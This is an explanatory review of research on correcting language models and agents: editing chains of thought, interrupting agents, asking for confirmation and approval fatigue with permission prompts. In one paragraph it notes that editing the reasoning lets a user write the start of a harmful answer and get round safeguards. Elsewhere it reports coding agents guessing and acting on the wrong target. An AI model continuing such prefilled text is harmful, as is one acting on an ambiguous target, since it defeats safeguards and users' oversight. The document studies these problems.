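Pausing at doubt words also worked better than pausing every 256 tokens, which gave 38.3% on the 2024 AIME, or after every sentence, which gave 51.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the evaluator being able to judge a completed stretch of reasoning more accurately than an unfinished one. If the model was trained only with pauses at doubt words, some of the advantage may come from that training.

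The reported reduction in reasoning length is less certain. According to the abstract, reasoning on the 2024 AIME was 81% shorter than that of QwQ-32B, a larger model. The averages in the main results, 1,182 tokens against 4,053, give a reduction of about 71%. Elsewhere the paper lists 1,998 tokens instead of 1,182 for the same setting, which would make the reduction about 51%.

Most of the feedback came from a model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. People gave feedback only in a smaller test, where five computer science graduate students judged 90 attempts from each set of problems. The table shows the share of these attempts that ended in a correct answer.

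| Problems | Original model alone | Trained, feedback from a model | Trained, feedback from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.9% | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| MATH-500 | 86.7% | 92.2% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 44.4% | 65.6% | 61.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 55.6% | 61.1% |
| GPQA | 25.6% | 66.7% | 64.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.7% | 36.7% | 34.4% |

Neither source of feedback was consistently better, and with 90 attempts, most of the gaps between them are only a few answers. On the 2024 AIME, the students spent about 27 seconds per problem over about four pauses, or about seven seconds per pause. That is enough time to see whether the reasoning has reached an answer, but hardly enough to check a step in competition mathematics. The results are therefore little evidence of how well people can correct a wrong step this way.

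The method also depends on the model hesitating. On GSM8K, whose problems resemble the trip budget, the model paused less than once per problem on average. If it writes "3 nights" and goes straight to the total, the user has no chance to step in, so users would still need a way to interrupt at any moment.

### When the model has already acted

An agent is a model that acts through other software, for example by opening web pages or editing files. It may complete some actions before it reads a correction. Suppose an agent books the hotel after working out line 2, and the correction "four, not three" arrives a moment later. If the product inserts the message at the next step, the agent can plan for four nights, but it already has a booking for three. An agent that simply follows the corrected plan might book four more. If the product holds the message until the end of the turn, the agent may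 also have bought train tickets for the wrong day by then. Stopping the run prevents further actions, but the booking still has to be cancelled separately.

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six models during 165 web tasks, including online shopping, map searches and work on shared code. Each interruption was a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the request or withdrew a detail. It arrived once the agent had taken 60% as many actions as it had in an uninterrupted run.

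When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 44%, and the three open models between 23% and 30%. Most successes came within the first ten actions. When the message corrected a mistake, Opus passed 50% after about 15 actions, while most models that never received the correction stayed near zero, so the agents clearly used many of the corrections. Zou and colleagues compared them with agents that never got the message, so it isn't clear how many failures came from the interruption and how many from the difficulty of the tasks.

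Interruptions also made some models write more without taking more actions. An added requirement raised Claude Haiku 4.5's output from about 3,900 to 5,600 tokens per task but barely changed the number of actions it took. The increase in output was largest on tasks it failed both with and without the added requirement.

By design, none of these messages invalidated work the agent had already done, so the study leaves out the hotel booking problem, even though the agents' actions had lasting effects on the websites.

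VibeTrace, a system for supervising coding agents, gives users more control over where a correction takes effect. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, first interviewed 12 experienced users of such agents. The participants found the usual choices too crude, since letting the agent continue could spread an error and restarting threw away good work. VibeTrace draws the agent's actions as a branching diagram, marks failed ones in red and lets the user intervene in three ways:

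- Comment attaches a note to part of the run, which the system can use to improve later tasks.
- Redirect starts a new branch from any earlier action and keeps the history before it.
- Outcome Correction gives feedback on the finished result.

Only Redirect lets the user go back to an earlier step and change course from there. One participant asked for a web application that suggests meals, and the agent chose a visual style without consulting him. He went back to the point just before the agent started building, kept the earlier discussion of features and told the agent to settle the design first. The agent then asked him about the design before writing any code.

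In a study with 20 participants, people using the diagram answered 95% of questions about what an agent had done and where it had gone wrong, compared with 76% using ordinary logs. They took 44 seconds per question instead of about 100. The diagram helps with the first of the five tasks in a correction, finding the place to correct, but participants answered questions about recorded runs and did not correct a live one.

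A second test measured whether agents could learn from corrections. VibeTrace turned feedback on 30 programming tasks into written advice, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash then attempted 20 new tasks five times each. Successes rose from 65 to 68 out of 100 attempts, and the cost fell by 15.5%. The feedback was simulated. When an attempt failed, the software went back and told the agent to locate the root cause more carefully and make a minimal fix. A person who knew what was wrong could have given a much more specific correction.

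Eight experienced users also tried the whole system and rated it 85.9 out of 100 on average on a standard usability questionnaire. Yan and colleagues describe cases where Redirect helped, but they do not report how often it turned a run that would have failed into a success.

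## Does editing the reasoning text work better than sending a message?

In most experiments, direct edits have worked better than messages, especially for small models. With a direct edit, the model doesn't have to interpret a message, but whoever makes the edit has to know what the corrected text should say.

### The edit as a procedure

The method that Choi and colleagues call in-place feedback has four steps:

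1. The user finds the wrong passage in the model's response.
2. The user replaces it with the right text.
3. The user deletes any later text that depends on it.
4. The model continues from the end of what is left.

Let x be the original request, a the text before the mistake, e the mistake and b the text after it. If the user sends a message f, the model reads the whole old response and writes a complete new one:

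y′ = M(x, a, e, b, f)

If the user replaces e with e′ and deletes b, the model writes only the ending:

b′ = M(x, a, e′)

The model no longer sees e or b.

In the trip budget, e is "3 nights" and e′ is "4 nights". The user has done the first three of the five tasks by hand, so the model only has to propagate the change to the hotel, the meals and the total.

Deleting everything after the mistake can discard correct steps. If the only error were a hotel rate of 130 in line 2, the meals line would still be right, so the user could keep it and delete only the total. On logic puzzles, Choi and colleagues' automated editor removed later steps only if they relied on the wrong value. It also removed the final table and added "Further reasoning:" to prompt the model to continue. In mathematics, each step usually builds on the one before, so a correction usually means discarding all the later steps.

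### Three ways to deliver a correction

The main comparison had three conditions, with GPT-5-mini again as the simulated user. In the first, the model received the critique as an ordinary message. In the other two, GPT-5-mini also turned the critique into an edit of the model's response. In the second condition, the software sent the edited response as a new user message below the full old dialogue. In the third, the model continued directly from the edited text without the old dialogue. The table shows the share of problems solved after nine rounds.

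| Problems and model | Message | Edited text sent as a message | Continuation from edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Gemma-3-4b-it | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| MATH-hard, Gemma-3-4b-it | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| MATH-hard, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |

The first two columns differ in who finds the place to correct, interprets the critique and applies it. When the editor did this work, Gemma solved nearly twice as many GPQA questions. The editor, GPT-5-mini, is much more capable than the two small models, so its skill may explain part of the gain. A person editing the text would have to do this work about as well to get the same benefit.

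Continuation also removes the old dialogue, so the last two columns differ in two ways. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to send the edited text as a message without the old dialogue. This version of GPQA had only 126 questions, and Gemma answered just two more of them correctly with continuation than with the edited message.

Another condition suggests that removing the old dialogue isn't enough by itself. The model received its latest response, errors included, and up to three recent critiques, but none of the earlier dialogue. On MATH-hard, Qwen scored 77.4% and Gemma 78.0%, both lower than with ordinary messages.

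On MATH-hard, sending the edited text as a message made little difference, and most of the gain came from continuation. The models may have already understood most of the mathematical critiques, leaving the editor little to add. Choi and colleagues do not explain why the results differ between the two sets of problems.

The small models also did better on logic puzzles, programming tasks and MMLU-Pro when they continued from edited text than when they received messages. On MMLU-Pro, all three small models did better after five rounds of edits than after nine rounds of messages. On the puzzles, edits helped the models fix more of the errors that the corrections did not mention. But the models sometimes undid an edit by returning to the cell later in their reasoning and filling it in again.

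### Larger models gain less

After four rounds on GPQA, Gemma-3-4b-it had solved 38.9% of the questions with edits and 15.1% with messages, a gap of nearly 24 points. The gap was 7.1 points for Gemma-3-27b-it and 2.4 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Choi and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps partly to the larger models' better instruction-following and partly to high scores that leave less room for improvement. The second reason fits GPQA poorly, since both larger models had still not solved about half the questions after four rounds of messages.

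The gap did not shrink everywhere. On logic puzzles with four corrected cells per round, Gemma-3-27b-it solved 65.3% with edits and 48.2% with messages. But when the simulated user corrected only two cells per round, Llama 70B did slightly better with messages (49.2%) than with edits (47.5%). With fewer corrections, more of the model's mistakes stay in the text it continues from. The larger models also generally preserved fewer correct cells with edits than with messages.

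All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and none has hidden reasoning. If the gap keeps shrinking as models improve, editing may add little accuracy for the leading models of late 2026, but Choi and colleagues did not test any of them. Editing should still save computation because the model reads and writes less text. In the fourth round on MATH-hard, Gemma-3-27b-it read about 6,250 tokens and wrote 1,100 when using messages, compared with 1,730 and 760 when using edits.

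### When people do the editing

In Choi and colleagues' user study, 15 researchers refined each summary in three ways: by message, by direct edit, and with a free choice between the two for each correction. The order varied. Participants rated each method from 1 to 10 on their satisfaction with the summary, how well the model took in corrections, how well it preserved good text, how well it improved parts they had not mentioned, and how tiring the work was. Editing scored higher than messages on all five measures, with the largest gap in tiredness, and having the choice scored highest on every measure.

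Participants typically used messages to restructure the summary and then edited the details by hand. Messages suited them when they knew what they wanted but not how to word it. Editing was quick for a word or phrase but tedious when they had to remove many small things. Some found it a slight burden to choose between the two methods each time and tended to edit by default.

The ratings do not show whether the mixture produced more accurate summaries. Summaries also test propagation less than calculations do, because replacing a clumsy phrase rarely changes the next paragraph, whereas changing the number of nights alters every line of the budget. The mixed method also had an advantage because participants could use whichever method they preferred.

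### Turning an edit into a new prompt

Most commercial services do not let a model continue from edited text. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, get around this by turning the user's edit into a new prompt, which any chat model can accept. The user edits the steps on screen much as in a word processor with change tracking. The software compares the old and new versions and treats the text differently depending on where it stands:

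- Before the edit, it removes filler phrases and masks the numbers.
- In the edited passage, it adds double asterisks for emphasis.
- After the edit, it deletes everything except section headings.

A second language model, the rewriter, then condenses the result into a short hint. The software sends this hint to the first model with the original question but not the old dialogue. If the user changed only line 1 of the budget, to four nights, the rewriter might receive "**The trip lasts 4 nights**", possibly followed by the headings "Hotel", "Meals" and "Total". The 360 from the old hotel line would be gone, so the first model could not copy it.

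Zhou and colleagues observed that models tended to reproduce their old, wrong continuation when the edited text closely resembled the original. Masking the numbers addresses this by reducing the similarity, but it also hides correct intermediate results, which the model then has to work out again.

Zhou and colleagues measured the correction rate, the share of attempts in which the model got the targeted step right. The simulated user was another language model with access to the reference solution.

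| Model | Correction rate with messages | Correction rate with Deep Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 70.9% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 72.0% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.5% | 78.2% |

The Qwen results come from Gaokao-MM, a set of Chinese university-entrance questions with images. The 7B model gained only 1.7 points, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that its limited ability restricted the gain. Choi and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with small models gaining most. Continuation gives a model finished text to build on, whereas Deep Interaction gives it a condensed hint and makes it redo most of the reasoning.

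The abstract claims that the correction rate improved by over 25%, which is a relative figure. GPT-4o's rise of 11.6 points is a relative gain of about 17%. The gains were larger on the group's own set of 20,000 difficult science and mathematics questions. On the mathematics questions, the correction rate rose from 55.2% to 72.2%, a relative gain of 31%.

As in Choi and colleagues' experiments, the message condition kept the full dialogue while the editing condition started afresh, so the cleaner context may account for some of the gain. The group also tested the method with parts removed or replaced. Replacing the edit with three rounds of dialogue lowered the correction rate by 10.9%. Leaving out the text processing lowered it by 23.3%, and leaving out the rewriter by 17.6%. Editing without the processing therefore did worse than dialogue. Zhou and colleagues note that users typically delete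 the steps after their edit but can miss some. Without the processing, those leftover steps would reach the model along with the correction.

The rewriter can also distort a correction before the model sees it, even when the user has typed exactly what they mean. GPT-4o judged that the rewriter preserved the intended correction in 87.2% of 617 cases. The model made the targeted correction in 89.0% of those cases, but in 69.6% of the cases where the rewriter had distorted it.

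It is unclear how well the simulated user represents real users. Of 200 difficult problems that the model had initially failed, it solved 172 within four rounds when students corrected it and 150 when the simulated user did. The simulated user's running totals were 0, 50, 100 and 150, which is oddly regular. If the comparison is sound, real users who understand the subject may do somewhat better than the main results suggest.

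Zhou and colleagues have put the method into a public platform built around the model SafeWork-R1, where invited users can try it with several models. Users can edit only the latest chain of thought, because changing an earlier one could contradict the answers that came after it.

### Trees, graphs and linked steps

The idea of correcting a chain of thought by hand dates to at least 2023, when Cai, Chang and Han published *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought*. According to Zhou and colleagues, the system generated several outputs, showed people the high-confidence answers and used their feedback to refine the result. Later designs focus on making long reasoning easier to read and change.

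Hippo, by Pang and colleagues, displays DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as a tree of topics. Users can edit, add, delete or regenerate any node, and Hippo then asks the model to answer from the edited reasoning. According to Pang and colleagues, the edited text replaces the original, although Choi and colleagues object that in such interfaces the model still reads its full earlier response. The more serious problem is that users apparently must themselves deal with any nodes that depend on the one they changed.

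Sixteen people tried Hippo and a plain-text version on everyday ethical dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. Participants could edit the reasoning in both versions, so the study compared layouts and did not test whether editing works better than sending a message. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over the reasoning at 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with plain text. Their satisfaction with the final response did not differ significantly. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the study could not measure accuracy.

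Even with Hippo, participants rarely changed a node unless the system had paused to ask them something. In the plain-text version, only four people typed in their own experiences or opinions. One participant knew that editing was possible but did not know where to start. The simulated users in the other experiments always make a correction, so their results are weak evidence of how often people would use the feature.

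*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) turns the reasoning into a graph that users can edit with three operations. Flagging marks a step as wrong, and the system omits that step from its next prompt to the model. Pruning deletes a step and everything that follows from it. Grafting attaches a step written by the user, and the model continues from there. To correct the budget, a user could flag line 1 and graft "The trip lasts 4 nights" onto it.

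In one example, a model counts the legs of the animals on a farm. It correctly reaches 98, then adds two for the farmer and answers 100. The user prunes the step about the farmer, which also removes the wrong total, so the answer becomes 98. In a basic Vis-CoT graph, each step leads only to the next, so pruning a step always removes every later step. Pruning the hotel line would therefore also delete the meals line, although the meals do not depend on the hotel.

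Vis-CoT reports large gains with Llama-2-70B-Chat, an old model. Accuracy rose from 74.8% to 91.7% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and from 68.0% to 92.0% on a set of planning tasks. But the evidence is weak. The 24 participants used either Vis-CoT or systems that let them do no more than accept or regenerate an answer, so the study did not compare edits with messages. Many people can solve school mathematics problems themselves, but the study did not measure how participants did without the model. The paper does not state how many problems each person attempted, and some of its references do not match its claims, such as a paper about audio-visual events cited for a well-known failing of language models.

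*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) addresses the problem of finding dependent steps. The model writes each step with the information needed to check it and references to the steps it relies on. Clicking a passage highlights its dependencies. In the budget, the hotel and meals lines would both refer to the number of nights, so the user could see at once which calculations that number affects.

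The user corrects a step by commenting on it. The system then keeps only the steps before the error, adds the comment, and has the model continue from there. This is partly an edit and partly a message, because the model no longer sees the wrong steps but still has to interpret the comment. Schröppel reports that the format did not reduce performance in mathematics and that users found it more useful and easier to use than an ordinary chain of thought. Yoo's Co-CoT numbers the steps through a prompt, so it needs no special interface, but Zhou and colleagues point out that it has not been validated empirically.

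### What the editor has to know

The automated editor in Choi and colleagues' experiments often made poor edits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 40.6% of the edits on MATH-hard to be appropriate, meaning that the editor found the right place, changed no more than necessary and deleted the right amount. Another 33.4% dealt with only part of the critique, and 18.2% deleted valid reasoning. On the logic puzzles, 53.9% were appropriate, but 39.9% left behind text that depended on the wrong value.

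Edits beat messages in most tests despite these mistakes. The editor rewrote valid text outside the critique's scope in at most 1.6% of cases, so unrequested improvements probably don't explain the gains. Choi and colleagues expect people to edit more cleanly and gain more. That is plausible for experts correcting short texts they know well, but the study did not measure how well people edit. People who miss errors when reading a chain of thought will also leave them in when editing it.

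Including a fix matters more than whether the user edits the reasoning or sends a message. When the critique identified the mistake but did not suggest a fix, Qwen solved 23.0% of GPQA questions with edits and 15.9% with messages. With messages that included a fix, it solved 46.0%.

A traveller who notices only that the total looks low is in a similar position. They could delete a suspicious line and have the model rewrite it, but the model may well repeat the mistake if nothing else has changed. If they supply a wrong value instead, the model may build a convincing calculation on it, a risk Zhou and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

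Direct editing can also help people get around a model's safeguards. A user could write the beginning of a harmful answer and let the model continue it. Choi and colleagues suggest passing edits through a safety filter first, but they leave its design to future work.

### Does the visible reasoning determine the answer?

Editing a chain of thought can change the answer only if the model relies on what the chain says. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a written chain may not faithfully represent how the model reached its answer, citing *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Editing an unfaithful chain can still change the answer, because the model reads the text before it answers.

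Several experiments show that editing a model's reasoning text can change its answer. Choi and colleagues' edits changed many final answers, and Cui and colleagues found that R1 could redo a multiplication correctly and still copy an altered digit into its answer.

But editing the reasoning doesn't always change the answer. In Phan and colleagues' tests, R1 models often carried a planted error through to the end of their reasoning but still gave the right answer. These models evidently used something besides their written conclusion. This protects users from some wrong edits, but a model could also ignore a correct one. Suppose the original request mentions three nights and the user changes only the reasoning to four. The model then reads both numbers and could still answer 480. Changing the request as well would remove the contradiction.

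In a physics example from *Deep Interaction*, the edited chain of reasoning still contains an error. Two objects weighing 10 and 6 newtons hang from a string over pulleys, and the model wrongly assumes that they are not accelerating. The user adds that they accelerate together under a net force of 4 newtons. The rewritten prompt includes the shared acceleration but keeps the model's old phrase about constant velocity or rest. The model solved the problem on its next attempt, so it must have given more weight to the user's addition than to the old phrase.

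In another of the paper's examples, the model reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel out. The question compares two power sources using graphs of voltage against current, where a steeper line means a higher internal resistance. The model has this rule right but misreads which line is steeper. The simulated user then wrongly tells it that a steeper line means a lower resistance. The model adopts the false rule, keeps its misreading and chooses the correct option. In the version with human guidance, it reads the graph correctly and chooses the same option. Readers therefore couldn't tell from the final answer alone which chain of thought was sound.

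## When should a system confirm its reading before acting?

A confirmation lets the user reject a misreading before the system acts on it. If a confirmation had shown that the model was about to count four days of meals, the user could have kept the wrong total of 520 out of the budget. But each question takes the user's time, and people who get too many questions stop reading them.

### Four ways to confirm

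A system can ask an open question, ask for a yes or no, mention its reading while it carries on, or show the change before making it. The table shows an example of each form for the correction "four, not three".

| Form | Example | What the user can catch | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What should be four?" | Nothing yet, because the model has not stated a reading | A misreading of the user's answer |
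| Explicit confirmation | "Change the stay to four nights?" | The wrong place or the wrong change | Mistakes made after the user says yes |
| Implicit confirmation | "With four nights, the total is 640." | The same misreadings, if the user notices them | An old value in one of the lines |
| Preview | The old and new lines side by side | Also a missed line or an altered rate | Effects outside the lines shown |

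An open question is useful when a model has no good guess about what a correction means. But a model that has confidently misread the correction won't ask one, and even if a model does ask, the user's reply ("the trip") may be as ambiguous as the original message.

A system that asks for explicit confirmation has to name both what will change and its new value. The user would say yes to "Change it to four?" whichever line the model was about to change, whereas "Change the stay to seven nights?" would reveal the misreading that led to the total of 1,120. Even after the user says yes, the model may still make the change incorrectly.

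Implicit confirmation takes almost no effort from the user, but its wording has to show how the system read the correction. The user can spot the misreading in "With four days of meals, the total is 520" but not in "Updated, the total is now 520."

Only a preview can show that the hotel line changed and the meals line didn't. A preview also takes the longest to read, though showing only the changed lines helps. Systems can combine the preview with an explicit question. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a consultant describes a scheduling agent that might set up a meeting with the wrong person. He made it show the user the proposed schedule and ask whether they were sure.

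### Grounding and repair in conversation

People constantly confirm what they have understood, mostly without asking. Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan called this process grounding in *Grounding in Communication* (1991). In their account, speakers and listeners work together until both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes, while trying to keep their joint effort low. A nod may be enough for a restaurant recommendation, but someone taking down a phone number will usually repeat it.

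When grounding fails, the speaker often finds out from the listener's next turn. Emanuel Schegloff's *Repair After Next Turn* (1992) studies how speakers then repair the misunderstanding, typically with something like "No, I meant the nights". Implicit confirmation depends on this kind of repair. The user can make the repair only if the response shows how the model read the correction, which a bare total rarely does.

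Designers of telephone services faced the same choice long before language models. A train information system could ask "Do you want to go to Boston?" or include the city in its next question, "When do you want to leave for Boston?" The second option saves a turn if the system recognized the city correctly, but if it got the city wrong, the caller has to reject it when asked about the time.

The caller's correction may also fail. Diane Litman, Julia Hirschberg and Marc Swerts found in *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2006) that the speech recogniser misheard corrections more often than other turns. Callers tended to raise their volume and pitch when correcting the system, and to draw out their words. Typed corrections avoid this acoustic problem.

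### The cost of asking and the cost of acting

Let p be the chance that the system has misread the correction, L the cost of acting on the misreading, and c the cost of asking. If asking always exposes a misreading, the system should ask when

p × L > c

Suppose an agent is about to change a hotel booking. There is a 10% chance that it has misread the user, a wrong booking would take 30 minutes to sort out, and a question takes 1 minute. The expected time lost by acting is 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes, so the agent should ask. If a reliable undo reduces the time needed to fix a wrong booking to 5 minutes, the expected loss is half a minute and the agent should act.

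The agent should ask when p, the probability that it has misread the user, exceeds c / L, where c is the time the question takes and L is the time lost by acting on a misreading. That threshold is about 3% if the action can't be undone and 20% if it can. In an ordinary chat, a wrong budget may waste only half a minute of the user's time. A one-minute question is then never worthwhile, and the model should just answer, "With four nights, the total is 640."

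Above all, the rule assumes that the system can estimate p. It also assumes that the system knows L, but an agent may not realise that a hotel charges for cancellation. Averages can hide rare disasters, so minutes are a poor measure when a mistake could delete someone's only copy of a file. Finally, the rule treats c as fixed, but a tenth question may annoy the user far more than the first.

Users catch only a share r of the misreadings they are asked about, so the condition becomes r × p × L > c. In the booking example without undo, asking is worthwhile if users catch half of the misreadings (1.5 minutes saved) but not if they catch a quarter (0.75 minutes).

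Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general rule that can compare several questions. The value of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b is the system's belief about what the user wants, V(b) is the expected value of the best action given that belief, y is a possible answer to the question, and b_y is the belief after receiving y. The system asks the question with the highest value after subtracting c, the penalty for asking, and acts once no question has a value greater than c.

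In the booking example, acting at once has an expected value of −3 minutes. An answer that resolves the ambiguity raises the value to 0, so the question is worth 3 minutes, as in the simpler rule. The general version gives a different result when two readings lead to the same action. "Four" could mean four nights or a checkout one day later, but both give 640, so asking which is meant is worth nothing. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes Ask2Decide, a benchmark that tests this distinction by including hidden facts that would not change the agent's plan. A good agent asks only about the few facts that would change its plan.

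*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work on the value of information from 1956 and 1966. REVOIR, a method from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), compares the best of several sampled questions with the best of several sampled actions. Its measure of user effort includes both answering questions and making corrections, so an agent can't score well on effort by asking nothing and leaving the user to fix the result.

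### Can a system estimate the chance of a misreading?

Dong and colleagues have the model itself assign a probability to each thing the user might want, predict the answers to yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, and revise its probabilities for each possible answer. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

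The table shows Gemini's scores on a mixture of two guessing games, where correctly guessing an animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10. The alternatives included never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, and asking until the model reached a set level of confidence. The researchers tuned these alternatives separately for each cost, an advantage the rule did not have.

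| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the best strategy was to ask no questions. The rule still lost points, so the model evidently overestimated the value of some of its questions.

The models' probabilities were also less accurate for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals, which is worrying because a good estimate of p matters most when a mistake is serious. The experiments used ready-made lists of questions and actions, whereas a model that receives "four, not three" has to generate the possible readings itself.

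*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) estimates ambiguity by simulating the user. Its method, INTENT-SIM, has the model write a clarifying question and then answer it ten times as the user might. A second model groups answers with the same meaning. INTENT-SIM then calculates the entropy of the groups, as Jiang and colleagues did for final answers.

For the request "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", eight in ten simulated users meant awards won and two meant nominations, an entropy of about 0.50. For the phrase "There, on the trunk", six in ten meant the back of a car and four meant a storage box, an entropy of about 0.67. A system that could ask about only one of these should ask about the trunk, because its meaning is less certain.

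The method is meant to separate uncertainty caused by an ambiguous request from uncertainty caused by the model not knowing the answer. Asking the user helps only with the first. If a model can't work out 4 × 120, for example, asking which nights the user meant won't help.

Zhang and Choi let each system ask a clarifying question on 10% of the requests and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved. Choosing requests at random would achieve 10%. INTENT-SIM achieved between 6% and 24% across six combinations of model and task, so it usually, but not always, did better than chance. The models were GPT-3 and Llama 2, which are far weaker than 2026 models. The questions also came from a system that knew the possible interpretations in advance.

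Clarification helps only if the model can use it. It raised GPT-3's accuracy on ambiguous factual questions from 51.8% to 61.8%, but the Llama 2 models did worse on ambiguous translations with it than without it.

Both methods get their estimate from the same model that may have misread the user. If every simulated user means the nights, the entropy is 0 and the system doesn't ask, even if the real user means the meals. Jiang and colleagues found that Llama models that gave the same answer across runs were the least likely to benefit from feedback. A confident misreading is therefore hard to detect and correct, which is a good reason for the system to state its reading even when p seems low.

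### Do agents ask when they should?

Tests suggest that many agents guess when they should ask. *ClarEval* (2026) gave eleven coding agents ambiguous instructions and found that most lacked the skills to clarify them systematically. Agents scored higher for finding missing requirements before writing code and lower for asking redundant questions.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five configurations of the coding tools OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on 69 types of task in deploying and running software. The researchers varied how clearly the instructions stated the goal, the target and the possible scale of damage, but kept the environment and the correct safe action the same. When the target was ambiguous, the agents often acted on the wrong one.

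Cues about the scale of damage had only a weak effect on the agents' behaviour. Under the ask-or-act rule, an agent should become more willing to ask as L grows, even if p stays the same.

Training can help a system decide when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its agent, also called CLEAT, asked a question before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. An agent that always asked would score 100% on that measure, so the researchers also included complete instructions and measured how often the agent chose correctly whether to ask. CLEAT did so 83.95% of the time, the best result of the methods compared. Some of the others asked about as often but were much less accurate in judging whether a question was needed.

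Counting an agent's questions can be misleading in other ways. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts only explicit requests to the user, not doubts in the model's hidden reasoning. But it still counts a question if the agent carries on without waiting for an answer. To estimate results, the benchmark replaces the outcome of any run containing a question with the average outcome for complete instructions. This assumes that the user's answer would have given the agent everything it needed, so it overrates agents that ask about the wrong detail.

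### When to stop during a long task

In a long task, a misreading wastes more work the longer it goes unnoticed. An agent that misreads the request at the start of a 20-minute task wastes 20 minutes of work if it waits until the end to confirm its reading, but only 5 if it confirms after 5 minutes.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents that planned trips, processed invoices, edited images and played a cooking game. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to confirm the result. Being able to take control at any time didn't solve the problem, because most were still unsure when to look. Participants didn't want to approve every step either, and one said they would rather do the task themselves.

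When participants noticed a problem, they usually read through the agent's history from the beginning to find the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the work. Zhou and colleagues modeled how long this takes and used the model to choose regular points at which the agent should stop for confirmation. In a second study, 39 of 48 participants preferred these stops to a single confirmation at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time on average. The stops therefore saved more time than they took, at least with agents that made mistakes and people whose job was to watch for them.

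An early version of Hippo, the reasoning-tree interface, paused at every node and asked the user to confirm the reasoning. Pang and colleagues found that this demanded too much attention, so in the later version GPT-4o flagged only the nodes where the user's preferences or circumstances seemed to matter. Users could skip the questions at those nodes.

That still produced near-duplicate questions. While planning a spring break, the system might suggest the Caribbean in one branch and a Caribbean cruise in another, and ask about both. Pang and colleagues added a filter that compared each new question with the earlier ones and removed close matches.

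Frequent questions can also reduce users' confidence in the system. One of the 16 participants in the main study said a model that needed so many confirmations did not seem very good. A neuroscientist who later used Hippo for their own research found that it did not always stop in the right places, though others valued the pauses.

### Approval without reading

Coding agents commonly ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. After enough requests, users may stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

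Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading them. Anthropic also reports a more direct test, in which an outside company paid 1,053 people to do coding work in a test environment and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

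At a catch rate of 13.6%, the question in the booking example would save 0.136 × 0.1 × 30, or about 0.4 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes. Someone who clicks without reading spends much less than a minute, but will also catch few errors.

People may be more careful with their own files than these testers were with a research company's files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the figures, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace most permission requests by default. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

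What the system asks the user to confirm also seems to matter. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan shows how the agent has understood the task, so the user has something to disagree with. Some users may also reject a reasonable plan to refine it, so the gap doesn't measure only how closely users pay attention.

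A request to approve a single command often tells the user little about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was not informative enough because it showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but can authorise anything in that script.

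Sometimes even a full description of an action isn't enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie elsewhere, such as in the steps before the action. Booking four nights looks harmless unless the user knows that the agent has already booked three.

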